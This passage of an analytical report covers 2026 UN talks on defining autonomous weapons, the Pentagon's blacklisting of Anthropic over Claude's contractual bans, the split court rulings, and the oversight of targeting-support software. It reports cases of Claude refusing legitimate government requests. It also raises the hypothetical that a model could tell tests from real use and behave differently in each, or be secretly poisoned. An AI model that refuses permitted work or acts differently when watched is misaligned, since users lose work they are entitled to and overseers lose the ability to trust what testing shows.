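In den Bosch, the chair, had also removed a paragraph on September 3. Chile described the paragraph as banning, among other things, the manufacture of autonomous weapons that nobody could use lawfully (United Nations (2026) transcript). In den Bosch explained that some delegations rejected "shall" because it sounded like treaty language, while "should" risked weakening existing obligations. Austria, Brazil, New Zealand and others regretted the removal.

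That ban would have suited the definition well. A weapon has its capabilities when it leaves the factory, before anyone has chosen a target or a place to use it, so a rule on manufacturing needs a definition based on capability. Rules on use can rely on the facts of each attack. States that have accepted Additional Protocol I must still review new weapons, but Türkiye isn't a party to it and said that it would conduct reviews only according to its own obligations.

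### A ban on targeting people

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC, 2026) wants stronger rules. It recommends that any binding agreement prohibit autonomous weapons "designed or used to target humans directly" and limit all others to attacking objects that are military by nature.

Tanks and warships are military by nature, but a house or a bridge can also become a lawful target if soldiers use it. Under this proposal, an autonomous drone could attack a tank, but a person would have to choose the target if it were a farmhouse where officers had set up a command post.

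The proposal relies on design and use, both of which paragraph 25 leaves out of its main test. A ban based on design alone would bring back the loophole that worried Ireland, because an army could buy a drone designed to attack vehicles and use it to attack people. The words "or used" close that loophole. A ban based only on capability would cover too many weapons, since software that can recognise a lorry can often recognise a person too.

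There is a good practical argument for treating people differently from tanks. A tank looks much the same whoever is inside, but whether an attacker may shoot a person depends on facts that a camera can easily miss, such as whether a soldier is trying to surrender or is too badly wounded to fight. The rule would keep weapons from searching for human beings, though it would not protect everyone, because a tank has a crew.

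Russia sees no convincing case for any new restriction and argues that autonomous weapons could reduce civilian harm in war. That may be true of a guided weapon that hits a tank more precisely than artillery would, and the Red Cross proposal would still allow it. Russia's argument is less persuasive for weapons that search for people, unless someone can show that these weapons recognise surrender at least as reliably as soldiers do.

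### The American definition

The US Department of Defense has had its own definition of autonomous weapons since 2012, in Directive 3000.09. *So Just What Is a Killer Robot* identifies the directive as the source of the most common definition of these weapons. The 2012 text covers any weapon that can "select and engage targets" after someone has switched it on, with no more input from a "human operator". *The Problem of Defining Autonomous Weapons* (Conn, 2016) explains that this expressly includes systems that a person supervises and can override. The January 2023 revision kept this test but changed "human operator" to "operator".

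| | Directive 3000.09 (2023) | Paragraph 25 |
|---|---|---|
| Main test | What the system can do | What the system is capable of |
| Functions | Select and engage | Identify, select and engage |
| Lethality | Not part of the definition | Must be able to cause loss of life |
| Targets a person has chosen | "Semi-autonomous" if the system is *intended* to engage only those targets | Outside the definition if people have determined the specific target or group |
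| Status | Internal policy of one government | Agreed by consensus, but not binding |

The American definition is broader because it requires one fewer function and doesn't mention lethality. However, the directive exempts cyber operations, so it doesn't fill the gap that Belgium identified.

The two texts differ most on targets that a person has chosen. For example, a navy might intend to use a missile only against ships its operators have selected, even though the missile will attack another ship if it loses the first. Under the directive, the navy's intention may be enough to make the missile semi-autonomous. Under paragraph 25, a person has determined the first ship but not the second, so the exclusion shouldn't cover a missile that can switch targets. The United States therefore defines autonomous weapons by their capability but uses intention to distinguish them from semi-autonomous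 weapons.

The directive also requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it doesn't set one level for every weapon. Like other internal policies, it can change without the agreement of other countries or a vote in Congress.

### The November Review Conference

The expert group's mandate ended with its report, so CCW members had to decide what to do next at their Seventh Review Conference in November. The group recommended that they endorse its text and agree by consensus on further work. Human Rights Watch counted 76 states in favour of negotiating a binding agreement, including 70 CCW members (55% of the membership). A year earlier, 42 states had said they were ready to move towards negotiations based on the chair's draft.

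Austria argued in September that another mandate only to discuss the issue wouldn't resolve anything, while Russia wanted the group to remain a forum for discussion. The conference also worked by consensus, so a majority couldn't settle the disagreement.

Members reached a compromise on November 21. They agreed to start developing international rules, and experts have two years to draft a text, according to The Science Diplomat's *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (2026). Reuters' *States Agree to UN Talks Aiming to Regulate 'Killer Robots' by 2028* (2026) also gives 2028 as the target. But members couldn't agree on a specific mandate to negotiate a binding ban, according to Ziegler's *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* (2026). JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) attributes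 this to opposition from the United States and Russia. The United States had proposed a five-year path to a non-binding agreement.

It is therefore still undecided whether the rules will bind anyone. The states that want a treaty could avoid the consensus rule by negotiating one outside the CCW, as others did for landmines in the 1990s. But AFP's *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact* (2026) notes that countries with the technology, including the United States and Russia, are reluctant to accept a binding agreement. A treaty without them would not cover some of the armies most likely to use these weapons.

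The definition could change too. Paragraph 25(c) leaves room for future understandings, and Türkiye relied on that paragraph when it called the wording descriptive. Governments that accepted an unclear phrase in a non-binding report may dispute it once it determines which of their weapons a treaty restricts. Any one of them could again ask the group to replace "is capable of" with "designed to", and withhold its consent to the whole text until the others agreed.

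## Claude in the US military: a dispute over built-in restrictions

No treaty bans autonomous weapons, but in early 2026 a contract barred the US military from using Anthropic's Claude for "lethal autonomous warfare" or mass surveillance of Americans. When Anthropic refused to drop these two restrictions, the Pentagon designated the company a supply chain risk. Two federal courts have since reached opposite conclusions about whether the Pentagon could do so.

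Anthropic argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous weapons, which is a claim about capability. The Pentagon argued that restrictions built into Claude might make an operation fail, which is a claim about behaviour. They also disagreed about deployment context, particularly whether the supplier or the state decides which uses to permit.

### From contract to blacklist

The fullest public account is the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), which Judge Rita Lin issued on August 27. American defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024. Since March 2025 the Pentagon has used Claude Gov, a set of models for national security customers, through Anthropic's partner companies. Anthropic obtained a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 it won a two-year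 agreement worth up to $200 million. Its usage policy for the Pentagon contained the two bans throughout but was otherwise looser than its commercial policy. By January 2026 the Pentagon policy allowed foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations.

In autumn 2025 the two sides discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, a Pentagon platform. The Pentagon wanted Anthropic to permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept the two bans. On January 9, 2026, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" clause into every contract for AI services.

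On February 24, Hegseth met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and gave the company three days to accept. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk. Alternatively, he might use the Defense Production Act to declare Anthropic essential to national security and compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions.

Amodei refused on February 26. The next day President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could have any commercial dealings with Anthropic. On March 3 Hegseth formally designated the company under two laws. One, 10 U.S.C. § 3252, lets the Pentagon exclude a supplier from national security systems. The other, 41 U.S.C. § 4713, comes from the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. Anthropic (2026) stresses in its appeal brief that these are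 separate legal powers. It challenged the two designations in different courts.

Emil Michael, the under secretary who had been negotiating with Amodei, wrote the four-page memo that justified the designation. In it, he called Anthropic a hostile party and an unacceptable threat to national security. On March 4, two days after the date on the memo, Michael told Amodei by email that they were "very close" to a deal.

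### Contract terms, trained refusals and technical limits

Judge Lin's order separates three layers of protection, which differ between the commercial product and Claude Gov. People on both sides of the dispute have spoken of Claude's "restrictions" or "guardrails" as if they were one thing.

| Layer | Commercial Claude | Claude Gov | What it describes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | Shapes what Claude does, including which requests it refuses | Models tailored to national security users | The model |
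| Monitoring | Detects harmful use as it happens and can sometimes intervene | Records risk scores that Anthropic can't see, and can't intervene | The system |
| Usage policy | Standard terms | Fewer restrictions, but includes the two bans | The deal |

The two bans existed only in the contract. Removing them would not have changed Claude Gov's weights or its responses to prompts. Anthropic also had no technical means of enforcing the bans and could not directly see how the Pentagon used the model.

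A trained refusal stays in the model even if the contract permits the task, so signing an "all lawful uses" clause would not have removed any refusals that Claude Gov still had. The Pentagon could then have been contractually entitled to an answer that the model was trained to refuse. The model might also perform a task that the contract forbids.

Technical limits are separate from contract terms and trained refusals. A model may try to tell an ambulance from a troop carrier and fail, regardless of what it is permitted or trained to do. Anthropic based its ban on autonomous weapons on this kind of limit. It based its ban on mass surveillance on the belief that AI makes possible forms of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. That ban becomes more important as models improve. Better models would eventually remove the reliability argument against autonomous weapons, although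 Anthropic could still object to such weapons on other grounds.

There is little public evidence on how often Claude refuses government work. Stanciuc (2026), in *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk label on Anthropic*, reports that the appeals court observed that built-in restrictions had more than once stopped Claude from doing tasks government users requested. In one known case, in 2025, the commercial model refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, and Anthropic worked with the government and its partners to fix the problem. This case shows that Claude can refuse legitimate government work, but it is weak evidence about Claude Gov, which Anthropic had tailored for different users.

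The Pentagon is well placed to measure how often Claude refuses requests, because it and the cloud companies already test each new Claude model before deployment with prompts that imitate real tasks. If Claude Gov refused none of 3,000 such prompts, its true refusal rate would probably be below 0.1%. That could still mean up to ten refusals in an operation that used 10,000 prompts. Whether that is too many depends on the task, since a refusal matters more when Claude is warning of a missile than when it is drafting a supply list.

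Anthropic's reliability claim also needs numbers. Amodei told the Pentagon that the proposed limits came from the company's knowledge of its models' "capabilities, edge cases, and failure modes", but Judge Lin's order gives no error rate. A useful figure would compare Claude's error rate in identifying targets with that of trained soldiers given the same images and time.

### Judge Lin's ruling

Michael's memo warned that Anthropic could disable Claude, or alter its behaviour, in the middle of a military operation. Judge Lin found this was wrong. Anthropic hands over a finished model, which doesn't change by itself, and Anthropic can't access, alter or shut down the model afterwards. To change the model, Anthropic has to train a replacement, which the Pentagon tests and decides whether to install.

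The government did not dispute this evidence but argued that Anthropic might "poison" a future version of the model with hidden flaws. It conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. The only thing it identified as specific to Anthropic was a lack of trust, so by then the designation described the supplier and no longer the technology.

Lin ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims:

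- **Free speech.** The government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for criticising it in public. Michael's memo listed the company's "increasingly hostile manner through the press" among the reasons its risk level had risen.
- **Due process.** Anthropic had no chance to respond before the government blacklisted it, and could have corrected the error about remote control if it had.
- **The definition.** Section 3252 covers the risk that an "adversary" will sabotage or otherwise subvert a system. Lin read this as aimed at covert acts, which openly refusing a contract term is not.
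- **Procedure.** The Pentagon gave no sign of having considered milder measures. Its own rules also require a risk assessment by the under secretary for intelligence, but Michael, who ran research and engineering, wrote it.

She also ruled against Trump's government-wide ban and Hegseth's order to contractors, which the government conceded had no basis in statute. But she left the Pentagon free to stop buying Claude.

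### The appeals court's ruling

The case about the 2018 Act went to the Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit. In April, three judges refused to suspend that designation while they considered the case. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* records that they weighed the financial harm to one company against the courts managing how the Pentagon obtains AI "during an active military conflict".

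At the hearing in May, two of the three judges, Gregory Katsas and Neomi Rao, focused on the technology itself. Katsas worried that the model was "still unpredictable", and Rao called it "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. These remarks would apply to any supplier's language model, so they are a better reason for the Pentagon to be careful with all of them than to exclude only one.

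The same two judges formed the majority on September 25. Katsas wrote in the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026) that the Pentagon had excluded Claude after Anthropic refused to relax its contractual prohibitions. The table compares the majority's conclusions, as Stanciuc reports them, with Lin's.

| Question | Judge Lin | D.C. Circuit majority |
|---|---|---|
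| Which law? | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | 41 U.S.C. § 4713 |
| Did the law cover this risk? | No | Yes; the Pentagon had "ample support" |
| Why did the Pentagon act? | To make a public example of a critic | Anthropic refused a term the Pentagon considered essential |
| Did Anthropic get a fair chance to respond? | No | Yes |
| Result | Designation struck down | Designation upheld |

The difference between the laws explains part of the disagreement. The definition in the 2018 Act refers to the risk that "any person" may sabotage or manipulate a product, whereas Section 3252 requires an adversary. The government therefore had less to prove about Anthropic's hostility in the D.C. case. The appeals court was also reviewing only the narrower exclusion, not Trump's ban or Hegseth's order to contractors.

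The courts' disagreement about motive is harder to explain, because both considered the same few weeks. The February ultimatum supports the majority, because Hegseth tied the threat to the contract term, which suggests he would not have carried it out if Anthropic had signed. Michael's memo supports Lin, because it relied heavily on what Anthropic had told the press, and giving newspaper interviews doesn't make software more likely to fail. The Pentagon had also accepted the two bans for about two years without calling them a security risk. The contract term probably started the confrontation, but it doesn't explain the memo's reliance on press statements.

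The majority was also concerned about "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" and making military operations fail, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). The evidence before Lin contradicts this concern if it means that Anthropic could switch Claude off remotely. If it means that Claude might refuse a task halfway through, it is a reasonable concern about trained behaviour, but the two contract terms would not cause the refusal.

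Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She had been one of the three judges who declined to suspend the designation in April, but at the May hearing she strongly criticised Hegseth's decision.

On October 13 Anthropic asked the panel or the full court to rehear the case. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) quotes its argument that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, even without evidence of hostility or bad motive. On November 20 Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before*, predicted that the full court would probably rehear the case, because it had reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018. Three cases are a small sample, but the ruling was also a split decision on a new question, which makes it a natural candidate for rehearing. Unless the full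 court intervenes, the surviving designation keeps Claude out of the Pentagon's supply chain.

### Who decides what the military may use a model for?

The Pentagon has a serious argument that doesn't depend on Anthropic being hostile. Commanders have to know in advance what their equipment will do, and voters can hold a president, but not a software company, responsible for a war. Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, who also filed a brief supporting the government in the appeal, argues in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* (2026) that Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty created when a supplier of critical technology reserves control over lawful military uses. The majority likewise held that the president and the secretary must decide "how best to balance the competing risks".

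The best evidence for this view is Michael's account of a meeting on December 4, 2025, at which he says Anthropic's leaders told the Pentagon it would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to one of the bans. Suppose that dozens of drones attack a base faster than its crew can aim at them, and the commander wants to let a system that includes Claude choose which to shoot down. If some of the attacking aircraft carried crews, or might have, the ban on lethal autonomous warfare could apply, and the commander would have no time to call Anthropic. The contract could not physically stop the commander from using the system anyway, but armies should not have to plan on breaking their contracts.

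Testing also can't remove every doubt about a supplier. Needham and colleagues found that models can often tell tests from real use, so a model could in theory behave well in the Pentagon's tests and refuse in battle. A company with strong moral objections to a use might have a reason to train a model that way, but the government identified no evidence that Anthropic had tried or planned to do so. A supplier that secretly disapproved of a use could also sign an "all lawful uses" clause and then sabotage its model. By refusing openly, Anthropic at least let the Pentagon know what it objected to.

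Anthropic's case is strongest on reliability. A developer usually knows more than its customers about how its model fails, and equipment sellers normally state their products' limits. If a crane manufacturer refuses to certify its crane for loads above ten tonnes, the army can buy a bigger crane, but it can't reasonably call the manufacturer a saboteur. Amodei also said publicly that military decisions belong to the Pentagon and that Anthropic had never objected to particular operations. He repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

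The surveillance ban reflects a judgment about what a democracy should allow its government to do. Legislators normally make that judgment, so the ban is less like a load limit. Anthropic can reply that it is only declining to take part. It can also point out that "lawful" is a loose standard for new technology. Surveillance law may not anticipate what AI can infer from data that officials already hold, and the Pentagon can rewrite its directive on autonomous weapons, which is an internal policy.

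Other companies have reason to care about the outcome. CCIA, a technology trade association that supported Anthropic in court, objects in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that the ruling widens the meaning of "supply chain risk" and leaves contractors uncertain. Many software licences limit what customers may do. A satellite company that forbids the use of its images to track journalists might now wonder whether that clause could make it lose every military contract.

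The government's conduct weakens its case for the label. In one meeting, Hegseth threatened both to exclude Anthropic and to compel it to supply Claude. A government that feared sabotage would be unlikely to force the company it suspected to keep supplying it, although the two threats aren't strictly contradictory, since depending on a supplier that may refuse is also a risk. According to news reports that Lin cites, the National Security Agency, which is part of the Pentagon, had begun using Anthropic's Mythos model by about April.

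The state should decide how its forces fight, and a company should be able to decide what it sells. These principles can both be right, because if the two sides can't agree, the Pentagon can buy from someone else. Hegseth told Amodei that it had many other vendors. Notice & Comment, a blog on administrative law, points out that the Pentagon chose a rarely used security law over ordinary procurement rules. The best reason to go beyond those rules is that a contractor might build Claude into a product without the Pentagon knowing. But Michael's memo didn't mention this problem, and Lin thought the rules already offered ways to deal with subcontractors.

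### Software that suggests targets

Much of the military use of AI falls between office work and autonomous weapons. *Targeting-support software* ranks or suggests targets for a person to approve. It typically collects images, intercepted signals and reports, marks possible targets, ranks them by priority and perhaps proposes a weapon for each. An officer approves or rejects each suggestion, and a crew carries out any approved attack. A language model could help at several points, for example by summarising fifty reports about one building.

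Public court documents establish only that Claude has had some part in military operations. The April order, reproduced in The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026), dates this use to 2024. Michael complained that an Anthropic executive, in a comment to a Pentagon software supplier, had questioned the use of Anthropic's technology during active operations. The D.C. Circuit's opinion also mentions a dispute over whether the contract barred Claude's use in an ongoing overseas operation.

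Lin found that the record didn't show whether the executive was worried about Claude's competence, law or morality, or something else. Michael identified no attempt to stop the use, and Amodei had told the Pentagon that Anthropic didn't object to it. Lin's order doesn't name the operation or describe Claude's task, so it provides no evidence about whether Claude suggested targets in Iran in 2026 or whether any particular strike depended on Claude.

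Even software that suggested every target in a war could fall outside the definition of autonomous weapons agreed in Geneva, because a person would still have to act before anything fired. Directive 3000.09 has a similar gap. The next table shows the same hypothetical software in three arrangements.

| Arrangement | Time for the officer | Autonomous weapon under the Geneva definition? |
|---|---|---|
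| An officer must approve each attack, and sees only a score | 10 seconds | No |
| An officer must approve each attack, and checks the original images | 20 minutes | No |
| The system attacks unless an officer stops it | 10 minutes | Probably |

Probably only the arrangement in the last row counts as autonomous, even though its officer has sixty times as long to prevent a mistake as the officer in the first row. The definition depends on whether a person has to act, not on how much thought goes into the action. Anthropic's ban on "lethal autonomous warfare" probably had the same gap, depending on how the contract defined the phrase. Anthropic couldn't see the Pentagon's prompts, so it would not have known which arrangement the Pentagon was using.

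A fuller description would start with the time available for each decision. If *k* officers each spend *h* hours a day reviewing *n* suggestions between them, the average time per suggestion in seconds is

T = 3,600 × k × h / n.

Five officers working eight hours each have 144 seconds for each of 1,000 suggestions. If better software produces 4,000 suggestions and nobody hires more officers, they have 36 seconds for each. The software's role in the chain of command is the same, but the officers have to check each suggestion much less thoroughly.

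The approval rate is also useful, though easy to misread. Let *q* be the share of suggestions that are correct and *d* the share of wrong suggestions that officers reject. If officers never reject a correct suggestion, the approval rate is

A = q + (1 − q)(1 − d).

Suppose that in one unit 95% of the suggested targets are correct and officers catch every mistake. They approve 95% of the suggestions, all of them correct. In another unit, only 90% are correct and officers catch half the mistakes. They also approve 95%, so the approval rate alone doesn't distinguish the two units, even though the second approves 50 wrong targets for every 1,000 suggestions.

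The military could tell them apart by inserting deliberately wrong suggestions during exercises and counting how many the officers reject. It could also check a sample of real targets after the attacks. Other relevant facts are how old the information is, whether officers see the evidence or only a score, and whether they can reject a suggestion without justifying themselves to a superior.

Most of these facts exist only in the military's records. A supplier worried about reliability could ask for them as a condition of sale, for instance a quarterly figure for the share of planted errors that officers caught. That would address its concern more directly than a ban on "autonomous" use, and no commander would have to call the company during an attack. But the Pentagon would have to tell a private company how often its officers approve the wrong target.
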